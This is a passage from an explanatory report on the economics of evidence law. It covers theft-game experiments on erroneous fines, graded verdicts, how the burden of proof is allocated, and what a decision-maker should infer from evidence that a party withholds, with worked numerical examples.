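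In the first study, 48 students made decisions under several sets of rules. When every thief paid the fine and no honest player did, stealing gained nothing, but 29.2 per cent still stole. Rizzolli and Stanca also tested three sets of rules that each made stealing worth €5 on average. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3 per cent stole. When every thief paid but so did half of the honest players, 86.5 per cent stole. When thieves had a 25 per cent chance of escaping the fine and honest players had a 25 per cent chance of paying it, 77.1 per cent stole.

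The difference between the effects of the two errors was small and only marginally significant, so another 144 students made one decision each. Of these, 75.0 per cent stole when thieves might escape a fine, and 91.7 per cent stole when honest players might be fined. The higher rate of theft under mistaken fines at first sight supports the idea that people resent being punished when they have obeyed the rules.

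Rizzolli and Stanca tested whether ordinary risk aversion explains the result. A student with €10 who pays a mistaken fine is left with nothing, whereas a thief who escapes goes from €10 to €20, and the first €10 may matter more to people than the second. The researchers therefore gave some students nothing to start with and let half of the thieves escape, so that escaping meant having €10 instead of nothing. In this group, 94.4 per cent stole. Others started with €20 and faced mistaken fines that would leave them with €10, and 77.8 per cent of them stole. The theft rate depended on which €10 was at stake, and the type of error made no detectable difference.

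Both errors weaken deterrence, and mistaken sanctions weaken it more if they would leave people very poor. But these students knew the exact chance of each error and had no useful activity to give up, so the experiment could not test for chilling. Kaplow relies on field research for evidence of chilling, such as research on doctors who avoid patients likely to sue.

Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair ran a similar theft game, which Rizzolli and Stanca discuss, and found that students' behaviour fitted deterrence theory only when sanctions were severe, perhaps because a milder threat displaced their own reluctance to steal. The legal economist Henrik Lando has argued that convicting the wrong person for a real crime need not weaken deterrence, because someone who might be blamed for a stranger's burglary runs that risk whether or not he commits one himself. Rizzolli and Tremewan have since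 extended the 2012 design to sanctions other than fines.

### Whether anyone could apply the best rule

Allen and Stein (2013), in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reject Kaplow's approach mainly because of the information it needs. For example, walking across a field, parking there with a lover, dumping clean soil and dumping toxic waste are all trespass, but their harms and benefits differ greatly. A legislature would have to divide every area of conduct into such categories, measure each one, and start again whenever people adapted to the thresholds. Allen and Stein consider the effort this would take practically infinite. Letting judges set the threshold case by case would be no better, because nobody could predict the result, and that unpredictability chills useful conduct.

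Kaplow answers that the preponderance standard requires nearly the same information as the best rule. To decide whether a defendant probably committed a harmful act, a court has to know how many people commit such acts and how many commit benign ones that look similar, and both numbers depend on the threshold. For the best rule, the court would also need to know only the size of the harm. Allen and Stein reply that real courts don't estimate these numbers but ask which side's story better explains the evidence. For that, a court needs to know about the event in dispute and how the world generally works.

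That is a fair description of courts, but it does not justify the preponderance rule as a way to influence conduct. A court that never asks how many useful acts its rule discourages will get the balance right only by luck. Kaplow also understates the difficulty of his own approach. Data on who would change their minds are much harder to find than counts of who did what.

Rough knowledge may be enough, though. In the worked example, the middle threshold is best for any number of benign opportunities from 82 to 2,656, so an estimate of 500 could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and still lead to the right choice. An agency that regulates one activity is also much better placed to make such estimates than a legislature trying to classify all human conduct.

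Allen and Stein also accuse Kaplow of ignoring priors, like a doctor who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is. Kaplow agrees that this would be a mistake in treating patients. The comparison does not carry over to deterrence, because the rule of proof may well affect whether a person commits a harmful act, whereas a treatment rule does not affect whether a patient is ill. Kaplow also accounts for how common benign acts are through γ, which raises his threshold.

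Their last objection is that the substantive law already balances harm against benefit. Conduct is negligent, for instance, only if its risks outweigh the burden of avoiding them. This narrows the range of acts at issue. But a careful doctor can still look negligent, and the definition of negligence does not specify how sure a court should be before holding her liable.

### Verdicts between guilty and not guilty

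A single threshold treats a barely proven case and an overwhelming one alike. *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing* (Siegel and Strulovici, 2019) proposes splitting convictions into two verdicts, with a lighter sentence when the evidence is weaker.

The worked example shows why this can help. The middle threshold catches 80 per cent of harmful acts (50 on strong evidence, 30 on weaker) and 10 per cent of benign acts (2 on strong evidence, 8 on weaker). Suppose the fine of 100 falls to 50 in weaker cases and rises to 130 in strong ones. A guilty person still expects to pay 0.5 × 130 + 0.3 × 50 = 80. An innocent person expects to pay 0.02 × 130 + 0.08 × 50 = 6.6, down from 10. Deterrence is unchanged, and innocent people bear less of the punishment because most of their convictions rest on weaker evidence.

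Fining only the strong cases, at 160, would do even better in this example. Grading is useful where such a heavy sanction is impossible or unjust. Siegel and Strulovici assume a limit beyond which punishing even the guilty does more harm than good.

Siegel and Strulovici propose a version of graded verdicts that convicts nobody new and lengthens no sentence, but shortens sentences when the evidence is weaker. This answers critics who object that graded verdicts let the state imprison people whose guilt is in doubt. If the single sentence previously given to everyone convicted was the best available, it balanced the value of punishing the guilty against the harm to the innocent across all convictions. Convictions on weaker evidence include a higher share of innocent people, so shortening those sentences somewhat is an improvement. Siegel and Strulovici show that this holds even after accounting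 for the effect on deterrence.

The guarantee depends on juries convicting exactly the people they would have convicted before. *Miscarriages of Justice in Judges' Mind* (Zarri, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would. Laboratory participants who played judges seemed to manage the risk of error by adjusting the verdict and the severity of punishment together. Jurors who can choose a milder verdict might use it on defendants they would otherwise acquit.

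Siegel and Strulovici also consider splitting acquittals into two verdicts, as Scottish courts traditionally did with "not guilty" and "not proven". Neither verdict carries a punishment, but "not proven" leaves a stigma. The split helps if it removes suspicion from innocent people more than from guilty ones, or if it stigmatizes guilty people without stigmatizing too many innocent ones.

Plea bargaining may achieve more than either reform. An earlier draft, Siegel and Strulovici's *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt* (2016), finds that a well-chosen plea offer combined with two verdicts performs better than any system of multiple verdicts without a plea offer. Defendants know whether they are guilty, so their response to an offer can reveal something that the evidence does not. *Judicial Mechanism Design* (2023), by the same economists, suggests varying the standard for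 conviction across crimes, which is close to Kaplow's conclusion.

### Rules that change what witnesses report

These models all take the quality of the evidence as given, but when the evidence is testimony, the rule can also change its quality. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, study a defendant who faces several accusations. Suppose he is 80 per cent likely to have committed each of two independent offences, and conviction requires a probability of 90 per cent. A court that judges each charge separately acquits him of both, even though the probability that he committed at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent. The legal scholars Alon Harel and Ariel Porat have argued for convicting in some such cases.

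Pei and Strulovici ask what happens if people know the court will pool accusations this way. Suppose a manager could abuse either of two employees. Each employee knows only what happened to her, and an accuser faces retaliation if the manager is not convicted. A convicted manager is punished severely.

1. One accusation cannot be enough to convict. If it sometimes were, two would always be enough, and the manager would never risk an offence. But then the court would have no reason to believe any accusation.
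2. Since only two accusations are dangerous, the manager abuses at most one employee.
3. An employee who has been abused infers that her colleague probably has not been, and will probably stay silent. Accusing him alone would expose her to retaliation for nothing.
4. An employee who has not been abused thinks it more likely that her colleague has been. If she has a grudge against the manager, a false accusation now looks more likely to succeed.

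Victims become more reluctant to speak and non-victims become less reluctant, so accusations are poor evidence and abuse remains common. Adding more potential witnesses makes their combined reports even less informative. The 96 per cent calculation fails because it assumes that the offences are independent, while the pooling rule gives the manager a reason to make them dependent.

If the court judges each charge separately, an employee's credibility no longer depends on her colleague. As the punishment grows, accusations become highly informative and offences become rare. When an organisation must consider the charges together, as an employer does when deciding whether to dismiss someone, Pei and Strulovici find that a milder punishment can work better. One accusation may then be enough, so victims have less reason to fear being the only accuser. Fewer managers offend, but those who do are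 more likely to abuse both employees.

These results come from a model, not data, and assume that witnesses reason carefully about what others have seen. They matter most where retaliation is a real danger and each offence has a single witness. A pooling rule is less risky where accusations are based on documents or recordings, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to come forward.

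## Deciding which party carries the burden

Moving the burden from one party to the other can reverse a decision even if the threshold and the evidence stay the same. This happened in the dispute behind *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The parents of a Maryland boy with learning disabilities thought his school district's education plan for him was inadequate and wanted the district to pay for private school. The administrative judge who heard the complaint found the evidence close, placed the burden of persuasion on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district bore the burden, the same judge ruled for the parents.

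Evidence is rarely so evenly balanced that the burden of proof decides the outcome. More often, the burden matters because the party carrying it will lose if nobody presents evidence, and so must either pay to present some or give up.

### The cost of producing evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which allocation of the burden resolves disputes most cheaply. In their model, a claimant alleges something, such as the defendant's negligence, and the defendant denies it. Both know what the evidence shows, but the court does not. The evidence is conclusive and comes as a whole, like a videotape that everyone accepts as genuine, and presenting it costs less than the amount at stake. Presenting it meets the burdens of production and persuasion together, so the model has only one burden.

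If the claimant carries the burden, she will present the tape only if it supports her. The defendant will never present it, because he wins without it if it supports him and loses by showing it if it doesn't. If the defendant carries the burden, the roles reverse. The court reaches the right decision under both rules, so the choice affects only how often someone has to pay for evidence, and how much.

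Let q be the share of claims that are true. The claimant should carry the burden if

q × claimant's cost of proof < (1 − q) × defendant's cost of disproof

Suppose 20 per cent of claims are true, proof costs a claimant 30 and disproof costs a defendant 10. The expected cost per claim is 0.2 × 30 = 6 if claimants carry the burden and 0.8 × 10 = 8 if defendants do. Claimants should therefore carry it, even though their evidence is three times as expensive, because four times as many defendants as claimants would need to present evidence. The two expected costs are equal when 10/(30 + 10), or 25 per cent, of claims are true. If 30 per cent were true, the expected costs would be 9 and 7, and defendants should carry the burden.

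The relevant share, q, is the share among cases that look like this one when the court assigns the burden. In the example, circumstances with a likelihood ratio of 4/3 raise q from 20 to 25 per cent, at which point the two rules are equally expensive. If both sides' evidence cost the same, reaching that point would take a ratio of 4.

Hay and Spier use the same reasoning to compare a burden of proof with an official investigation. An official who does not know the facts has to investigate every case, whereas a party who knows them will present evidence only when it helps. Suppose the licensing authority makes its 100 makers prove that their machines are safe, at a cost of 10 each. If the makers know which machines are safe and cannot fake the proof, only the 30 with safe machines will pay, for a total of 300. The authority could test all 100 machines itself for less than that only if each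 test cost less than 3.

The relevant cost includes obtaining evidence from the other side. When the defendant holds all the files, a claimant with the burden may demand and read thousands of pages the defendant already knows are useless, because she has no reason to take his word for it. The cost also depends on what people recorded before the dispute. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Presumption of Negligence*, therefore include investment in evidence technology among the things a presumption changes.

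### Which claims people bring

The calculation so far takes the share of true claims as given, but people decide whether to sue partly based on who carries the burden. Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997) starts with a case in which the usual practice of putting the burden on claimants seems to be a mistake. Suppose both parties know the facts and every lawsuit goes to trial. Nobody would bring a false claim, because it would lose under either rule. Only true claims would reach the court, so making claimants prove them would waste money. If defendants carried the burden instead, they would have nothing to present, and true claims would succeed without any evidence.

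The traditional reason for putting the burden of proof on claimants is that they are the ones asking the court to act. Hay replies that a lawsuit takes two parties, since the defendant could have avoided it by paying what the claimant asked. Putting the burden on claimants makes sense only if some of them are in the wrong, and Hay gives two reasons why they might be.

Claimants may not know whether their claims are sound. Suppose a claim is worth 50, evidence costs either side 25, and both sides think the claimant has a 40 per cent chance of being right. If she carries the burden, she does not sue, because she would spend 25 on evidence to gain an average of 0.4 × 50 = 20. If the defendant carries the burden, she sues, and he presents the evidence because it is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to him. Across 100 such disputes, claimants give up 40 sound claims if they carry the burden, and defendants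 spend 2,500 on evidence if they carry it. Placing the burden on defendants is therefore better only if each lost sound claim does more than 2,500 ÷ 40 = 62.5 of harm to society. That is more than the claim is worth to the claimant, but the harm could be that large if unpaid claims also weaken deterrence.

The other reason is settlement. In Hay's example, a sound claim is worth 100 in court, an unfounded one is worth nothing, and evidence costs either side 25. He assumes the parties know the facts and split whatever they save by avoiding a trial.

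| | Claimant carries the burden | Defendant carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Sound claim | Settles for 87.5 | Settles for 100 |
| Unfounded claim | Not brought | Settles for 12.5 |

Suppose a claim is worth 100 and the party with the burden of proof must spend 25 to meet it at trial. A claimant with a sound claim and the burden would keep 75 after a trial, so she settles for something between 75 and 100. A defendant with the burden would pay up to 25 to avoid having to disprove an unfounded claim, so the claim is worth making even though both sides know it is false. If the parties settle at the midpoint, whoever is in the right loses 12.5 by carrying the burden.

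The better rule therefore depends on what share of the people who could make a claim have a sound one. If 20 of 100 potential claimants do, putting the burden on claimants costs those 20 a total of 250, while putting it on defendants gives 1,000 to people who are owed nothing. Hay thinks sound claims are a small minority of potential disputes, since any car accident, business deal or quarrel between neighbours could lead someone to demand money. Counting only filed lawsuits would be misleading, because a burden on claimants has already kept many unfounded claims out of court.

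Hay finds four reasons to avoid putting the burden on a party: it is probably right, its evidence is expensive, it has a lot at stake, or a mistake against it would do society a lot of harm. The stakes may explain why people who allege fraud have to prove it, because someone found to have committed fraud may lose far more in reputation than the sum in dispute.

### When the parties differ in what they know and can afford

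In Sobel's *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (1985), each side knows the strength of its own claim and can pay to prove it. Neither can fake evidence, but both can withhold it. The judge rules for whichever side seems to have the better claim, based on what each did or did not present. This can produce two stable patterns of behaviour: either both sides have some chance of winning without presenting anything, or one side wins only if it proves its claim. A burden of proof selects one of these patterns by setting everyone's expectations. Sobel compares how well different burdens serve society and finds that none is clearly best.

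Hay and Spier point out that the same thing can happen in their model if the court has not bound itself to a rule. If everyone expects the defendant to present any favourable evidence he has, the court has good reason to rule against him when he stays silent, which in turn gives him reason to present it. A decision-maker may therefore be able to place a burden even if it cannot commit to a rule. Emons and Fluet (2019) describe a cruder method, in which one side is barred from reporting. The burden then falls on the other side, because its silence will tend to count against it.

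These models assume that the parties know how strong their claims are. In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2012) study rivals who pay for information that might help either of them, as when political parties campaign for votes. A 2006 draft also applies the model to trials. At first, the two advocates and the court think each side is equally likely to be right. Whoever is behind can pay for more information, which may move the court's opinion toward either side, and the trial ends when that advocate gives up. An advocate with low costs holds out longer, which also discourages the opponent.

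A trial is most informative when both sides are willing to continue, so the court is less accurate when one advocate gives up much sooner than the other. Suppose one advocate gives up only when the probability that it is right falls to 10 per cent, and the other gives up at 40 per cent. In the model, the more stubborn advocate wins 80 per cent of trials, although it is right in only half of them, and the court decides correctly 66 per cent of the time. If both gave up at 25 per cent, the court would be right 75 per cent of the time.

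The draft proposes requiring a probability above 50 per cent before the low-cost advocate can win. That advocate is then behind more often and has to pay for more of the information. At the most accurate threshold, the high-cost advocate wins more than half of the trials, so the rule more than offsets that advocate's cost disadvantage.

The draft uses "burden of proof" for what this report calls a threshold, but changing it also changes who has to pay. Like Hay and Spier, the draft favours putting the work on the party with cheaper evidence, though to improve accuracy rather than to save money. It also treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections as equally bad. An authority that has set its threshold at 75 per cent because wrong acceptances are worse cannot also set it at the level that draws the most information from the parties. It would have to compromise or reduce the poorer side's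 costs directly.

### Effects on earlier conduct

Hay and Spier argue that the burden of proof need not affect how careful people are. In their model, negligent people pay for the accidents they cause and careful people do not, whichever side has to present the evidence. A careful defendant with the burden must pay to prove his care after an accident, but being careful is still cheaper than being negligent, as long as the law requires only precautions worth their cost.

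Gómez (2001), in *Burden of Proof and Strict Liability*, shows that this conclusion depends on how the law measures damages. Suppose negligent people are liable only for the extra harm that their negligence causes, and not for accidents that would have happened anyway. Care is then worthwhile for a defendant with the burden only if

cost of care + (probability of an accident despite care × cost of evidence) < expected harm that care prevents

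Gómez gives no figures for this condition, but suppose care costs 50, evidence costs 200 and an accident does 1,000 of harm. In an ordinary activity, care reduces the probability of an accident from 20 to 10 per cent and so prevents 100 of expected harm. Being careful costs 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70, so people take care. In a dangerous activity, care reduces the probability from 50 to 40 per cent. This also prevents 100 of expected harm, but being careful costs 50 + 0.4 × 200 = 130, so people do not take care. Without the burden, care would cost 50 in both activities, and people would take it in both.

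A burden meant to make dangerous businesses more careful could therefore make them less careful, because even careful operators would still have accidents and have to prove they were not at fault. Gómez uses this argument to criticize the Spanish Supreme Court, which had treated shifting the burden as nearly the same as strict liability, where injurers pay whether or not they were at fault. For dangerous activities he prefers actual strict liability, which gives people a reason both to be careful and to do less of the activity.

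Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000), in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, study cases in which the burden affects both how hard people work and whether anyone sues them. A client hires an agent at a fixed wage and can see whether the project succeeded, but not whether the agent made an effort. If it fails, the client can sue. Bernardo and Talley (1999), in *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation*, write the chance that the court holds the agent liable as

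client's evidence / (client's evidence + b × agent's evidence)

The presumption is the weight b. If both sides present the same amount of evidence, the client wins half the time when b is 1, a quarter when b is 3, and three quarters when b is 1/3. So a presumption can favour one side slightly without making it win automatically.

Agents who worked hard can produce evidence more easily than agents who did not, so they present more of it and lose less often. This gives agents a reason to work hard only if clients sue. A strong presumption in favour of agents makes lawsuits pointless, so agents stop trying. A strong presumption in favour of clients makes agents work harder but leads to more lawsuits. If that presumption is strong enough, even hard-working agents do not defend themselves, and the trial no longer distinguishes them from agents who shirked. With a moderate presumption, some agents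 shirk and some clients sue. The best choice depends on how much the agent's effort matters compared with the cost of litigation.

### How courts assign the burden

Claimants carry the burden on most issues, and Hay and Spier think their model can explain this. Suppose people comply with the law 90 per cent of the time and claimants' evidence costs 50 per cent more than defendants'. The claimant should still carry the burden unless the circumstances of the case are more than six times as probable if the defendant broke the law as if the defendant complied.

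Some accidents meet that condition. If a patient leaves surgery with an instrument still inside her, the surgeon was almost certainly careless. A failed operation is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because careful surgeons' operations sometimes fail too. The doctrine in Cheng's example, known as *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), covers only the first kind of accident. Gómez describes a Spanish case from 1998 in which a woman went into a clinic for a bunion operation and died of tetanus a few days later. Her widower won without direct proof of what the clinic had done wrong. Hay and Spier treat the doctrine as moving the burden to the defendant. In many American courts, it only allows the jury to infer negligence, and the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant.

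Gómez's argument about dangerous activities applies here too. The more accidents an activity causes even when people are careful, the weaker an accident is as evidence of carelessness. Danger alone is therefore a poor reason to shift the burden to the defendant, though shifting it may still be right if the defendant can produce evidence much more easily than the plaintiff.

Other exceptions do depend on which party can produce evidence more easily. Borrowers have to prove repayment because they can keep a receipt, while a lender would have to prove that nothing was paid. American taxpayers generally carry the burden when they dispute a tax bill, because they know their own finances. Someone who was looking after another person's goods when they were damaged has to explain how it happened.

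Hay and Spier's explanation fits these rules well, but they don't measure costs or probabilities, so almost any exception can be attributed to one or the other. Their model is more useful for making people who propose a rule state their estimates of both than for showing that courts have got the rules right.

*Schaffer* is harder to reconcile with the idea that the burden should fall on the party with better access to the evidence. The school district wrote the education plan, employed the specialists and kept the records, but the Supreme Court put the burden on whichever side was seeking relief, which meant the parents. Justice O'Connor's majority opinion relied mainly on the default rule. She agreed that school districts have an advantage in information, but noted that Congress had already responded by letting parents see their child's records and, in some circumstances, get an independent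 evaluation at public expense. She also refused to assume that every plan is invalid until the district shows otherwise.

In Hay and Spier's terms, the Court thought that most plans were adequate and that the law had made the parents' evidence cheaper. Both points support its decision, but the Court gave no figures for either. Parents have a right to see records, but many cannot afford an expert to interpret them. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, also expected the burden to affect the plans, since a district that would have to defend a plan has more reason to write a good one. She observed that the district in this case offered the boy a suitable plan only after the lower court had put the burden on the district. One case cannot establish that the burden was the cause, but a comparison of litigation costs leaves out this kind of effect. New York and New Jersey later passed laws that put the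 burden on school districts.

### Signs of a misplaced burden

If the burden wrongly falls on claimants, the main symptom is that people with sound claims don't sue. Their claims leave no court records, and few lawsuits can also mean that few people are doing anything wrong. Finding the missing claims therefore requires comparing the number of lawsuits with an independent count of the harm, such as hospital records or a survey. Small claims should disappear first. If evidence costs 25, a claimant who is owed 20 won't sue even if she is certain to win.

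If the burden wrongly falls on defendants, they will pay to get rid of unfounded claims. In Hay's example, they always settle for less than the 25 it would cost to disprove the claim, whatever the claimant demanded. Many small settlements just below the cost of a defence are therefore a sign that the burden may be misplaced, especially if claimants drop their cases when a defendant refuses to pay. If a claim is for less than it would cost to disprove, even an innocent defendant will pay it in full.

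Another sign that the burden may be misplaced is that the party carrying it spends most of its money getting evidence from the other side. Moving the burden might save money, but so might leaving it in place and requiring the other side to hand over specific records. Requiring the records is safer when most of the people who would gain from moving the burden are in the wrong.

A misplaced burden and a badly set threshold can both make sound claims fail, but claimants behave differently before the decision in each case. If they present good evidence and still lose, the threshold may be too high. If sufficient evidence exists but they never present it, they probably cannot afford to, and lowering the threshold will not help unless it also makes proof cheaper.

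## Deciding what to infer from evidence that is not shown

When a party presents no evidence, the decision-maker often cannot tell whether the party could not afford it, has none, or is hiding something. The problem is clearest with verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake, such as a test report that the laboratory will confirm.

### Why everything can come out

Suppose a seller has an engineer's report on a used machine. The report states the machine's value, which is equally likely to be 90, 60 or 30. The buyer knows that the seller has the report and will pay the machine's average value given what she has seen. Showing the report costs nothing.

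1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the overall average of 60. Sellers with a machine worth 90 would therefore show their reports.
2. Only machines worth 60 or 30 would then come without a report, and buyers would pay 45 for them. Sellers with a machine worth 60 would therefore show their reports too.
3. That leaves only the machines worth 30, so buyers pay 30 when a seller shows nothing.

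Buyers end up knowing the value of every machine, although no law makes sellers disclose it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version of this result and credits the argument to Sanford Grossman. In Milgrom's model, a salesman on commission can conceal data about his product but cannot misreport it. He can also be vague, such as by saying that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, but the buyer will then assume that the product only just meets the standard. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

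The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap. If showing the report costs 20, a seller whose machine is worth 90 still shows it and keeps 70. A seller whose machine is worth 60 would keep only 40, so he stays silent and accepts 45. In this example, buyers can learn the value of every machine only if disclosure costs less than 15.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman shows her the most favourable results, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he showed. Someone who sees the best five of 20 test results can reason this way only if she knows that there were 20.

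All this requires a buyer who thinks about the seller's motives. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between informed parties can reduce or remove that requirement if their interests are sufficiently opposed. In a trial where both sides have the whole file and can present it easily, any document that matters helps one side, and that side will show it, so even a naive judge would see everything relevant. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competing parties and a sceptical attitude.

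### When silence may be honest

Milgrom's proof assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can't check it, a seller with bad news can pretend to have nothing to report.

Suppose there are 120 sellers and only half have reports. Of those 60, 20 have machines worth 90, 20 have machines worth 60 and 20 have machines worth 30. The other 60 sellers have the same mix of machines but cannot prove anything about them. If the 20 sellers with bad reports keep quiet, buyers face 80 silent sellers. The average value of their machines is

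(60 × 60 + 20 × 30) / 80 = 52.5

A careful buyer should therefore pay 52.5 when she sees no report. At that price, sellers whose reports show 60 or 90 still disclose them and those whose reports show 30 still hide them, so nobody has a reason to change. Half of the silent sellers have the worst kind of machine, compared with a third of all sellers, but only a quarter of the silent sellers are hiding a report. Assuming the worst would be unfair to the honest majority, but ignoring the silence would lead her to overpay by 7.5.

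The more sellers have reports, the more suspicious the buyer should be when a seller doesn't show one. If 90 per cent of sellers had reports, a machine offered without one would be worth 37.5 on average. If only 10 per cent did, it would be worth about 59, and she could almost ignore the missing report.

### Which party should lose when both are silent

In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator decides how much a defendant must pay a plaintiff. He relies on verifiable evidence from the two sides but cannot verify how much each of them knows, so he cannot assume they have disclosed everything. Shin derives a simple decision rule that depends on how well informed each side is likely to be.

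A stripped-down case makes the direction of the change clear. Suppose a record exists that would settle whether the defendant was negligent. The plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance of holding a copy and the defendant an 80 per cent chance, independently of each other. If the claim is true, only the plaintiff would want to show the record, so the arbitrator will not see it 40 per cent of the time. If the claim is false, only the defendant would want to show it, so the arbitrator will not see it 20 per cent of the time. In general:

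likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − plaintiff's chance of having the record) / (1 − defendant's chance of having it)

Here the ratio is 0.4/0.2, or 2. If the two sides started at even odds, the claim is now about 67 per cent likely to be true, and the arbitrator should rule for the plaintiff. If the plaintiff were the better-informed side, the ratio would be 1/2 and the arbitrator should rule for the defendant. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model. They find that the burden should tend to fall on the better-informed party, because that party would probably have shown helpful evidence if it existed. Hay and Spier gave a different reason, which was that one party's evidence is cheaper.

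The example also helps explain a result in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998), which compares an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. Hearing the parties works better because the arbitrator can then allocate the burden of proof. Suppose half of all claims are true. If the defendant bears the burden, the arbitrator is wrong only when a claim is false and the defendant has no copy of the record, which happens in 10 per cent of cases. An investigator who finds the record 70 per cent of the time, the average of 60 and 80, and otherwise guesses will be wrong in 15 per cent of cases.

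In the 1996 draft of the article, Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns from improving a party's information. In the simplified case, the error rate depends only on the better-informed party, so improving that party's information reduces errors, while slightly improving the other party's does not. If each party had a 70 per cent chance of holding the record, hearing them would be no more accurate than investigating.

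This comparison has little bearing on actual civil courts. Several economists, including Froeb and Kobayashi, have modelled the inquisitorial system as one in which a neutral official finds the evidence. Demougin and Fluet point out that even in civil-law countries, the parties to a private suit supply most of the evidence. The main practical difference is that the judge there does more to question the parties and tell them what is missing.

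### Incentives for care when the parties distort the evidence

An arbitrator who only wants to be accurate can stop there, but a court may also want to influence conduct. Shavell (1989), in *Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals*, models people who decide rationally what evidence to offer. He notes that a tribunal may never hear from a witness unless the person appearing before it names the witness.

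Suppose a tribunal imposes a fine of 20 on people who show favourable evidence, 80 on those who show unfavourable evidence and 50 on those who show nothing. Anyone with unfavourable evidence will hide it and pay 50. Raising the fine for silence to 80 removes the reason to hide it, but people who behaved well and have no evidence must then pay 80 too.

Demougin and Fluet look for the rule that gives potential wrongdoers the strongest incentive to take care. In a medical version of their model, a doctor decides whether to be careful, and a patient who is harmed can sue. Each has a basic file and may have a second one, which they can hide but not forge. As in Kaplow's model of deterrence alone, the best rule holds the doctor liable whenever the evidence is more probable from a careless doctor than from a careful one. Here the evidence includes either side's failure to show a second file.

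A court applying preponderance must start from even odds to follow this rule. Demougin and Fluet therefore rely on exclusionary rules, which bar evidence about a defendant's character, reputation or general tendency to be careless. They interpret these rules as requiring the court to ignore what it knows about such defendants and start from even odds. An earlier paper, *Preponderance of Evidence*, also finds that preponderance with exclusionary rules gives the strongest incentives for care, even when the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort it.

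In one of Demougin and Fluet's numerical examples, the basic file alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.90, which slightly favours the defendant. A second file could decide the case either way. If the defendant has an 80 per cent chance of holding it and the plaintiff has a 60 per cent chance, its absence raises the ratio to about 1.2, and the defendant should pay. If those chances are reversed, the ratio falls to about 0.65, and the defendant should win. The standard of proof is the same in both cases. When patients can rarely get more than the basic file, a court can draw a stronger inference from the doctor's silence and does not need to lower the standard.

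These results support preponderance only as a way to deter carelessness. The model leaves out chilling, settlements and the effort of finding evidence, and it assumes that mistaken verdicts are harmless in themselves. Demougin and Fluet expect that a court concerned about litigation costs would need a stricter standard.

### Expectations that confirm themselves

Expectations about who will present evidence can be self-fulfilling in Demougin and Fluet's model, as in Hay and Spier's. Suppose the doctor is the better-informed party, but everyone expects patients to lose when the only evidence is the basic file. The doctor then has no reason to pay to produce the second file, so its absence is not suspicious. The likelihood ratio stays at 0.90, and the court correctly rules against the patient. Both this outcome and the one in which a silent doctor pays are consistent with careful inference,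 but only the second gives doctors the best incentive to be careful.

The licensing authority could face the same problem. Suppose 80 of the 100 machines are safe, and half the makers of safe machines and half the makers of unsafe ones have a conclusive test result. The authority still needs to be 75 per cent sure before it licenses a machine.

If makers expect refusal unless they show a result, the 40 with good results will show them. The remaining 60 machines include 40 safe ones, so each is only 67 per cent likely to be safe, and the authority is right to refuse them. But if makers expect a licence without showing anything, none will show results. Each of the 100 machines is then 80 per cent likely to be safe, and the authority is right to license them. Refusing silent makers keeps out 40 safe machines, for a loss of 40, while licensing them lets in 20 unsafe machines, for a loss of 60.

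A burden fixed by a statute or a higher court can select the better outcome, but it has to cover a large class of cases. The doctor may be better informed in some of them and the patient in others. The trial judge can be more precise by announcing, after seeing the basic file, who will lose without further evidence. German judges do something similar when they warn a party that the court is likely to rule a certain way unless it presents more convincing evidence. They record the warning, which makes it hard to ignore later. Demougin and Fluet show that binding announcements lead to the best outcome, and that non-binding ones do too if the parties believe credible statements.

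### Whether people are sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which one player knew a piece of information and could reveal it to another. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many uninformed players were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted this fairly accurately, and those who expected their partners to be more trusting withheld more.

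In the used-machine example where every seller has a report, suppose buyers infer nothing from silence and keep paying 60. A seller whose machine is worth 60 then gains nothing by showing his report. If he keeps quiet, the machines whose reports are not shown are worth 45 on average, and buyers overpay by an average of 15. The same mistake would reverse the licensing authority's decision if makers with good results were showing them. The authority would think a silent maker's machine was 80 per cent likely to be safe, when the correct figure was 67 per cent.

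The experiments suggest that a regulator who keeps learning how silent applicants turned out may draw better inferences than a juror who hears one case. In a 2015 version of the study, Jin and colleagues found that players also drew better inferences when they saw how often others had disclosed at each level of quality. An authority could give its staff similar figures from past applications. But the experiments used simple games, and a juror may need less help when the opposing lawyer points out a missing document.

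### Choosing a response to silence

With 80 safe machines and half the makers holding results, the authority's main options compare as follows:

| Rule | Unsafe machines licensed | Safe machines refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| License silent makers | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Refuse silent makers | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Compel makers to show any results, and license those with none | 10 | 0 | 30 |

An adverse inference is a conclusion, drawn from a party's failure to show evidence, that the evidence was unfavourable. It is easy to apply, but it hurts people who never had any evidence, so its strength should depend on how likely the party was to have had any. In the licensing example, if makers with good results have a reason to show them, silence should halve the odds that a machine is safe. If 90 per cent of makers had results, silence should divide the odds by ten.

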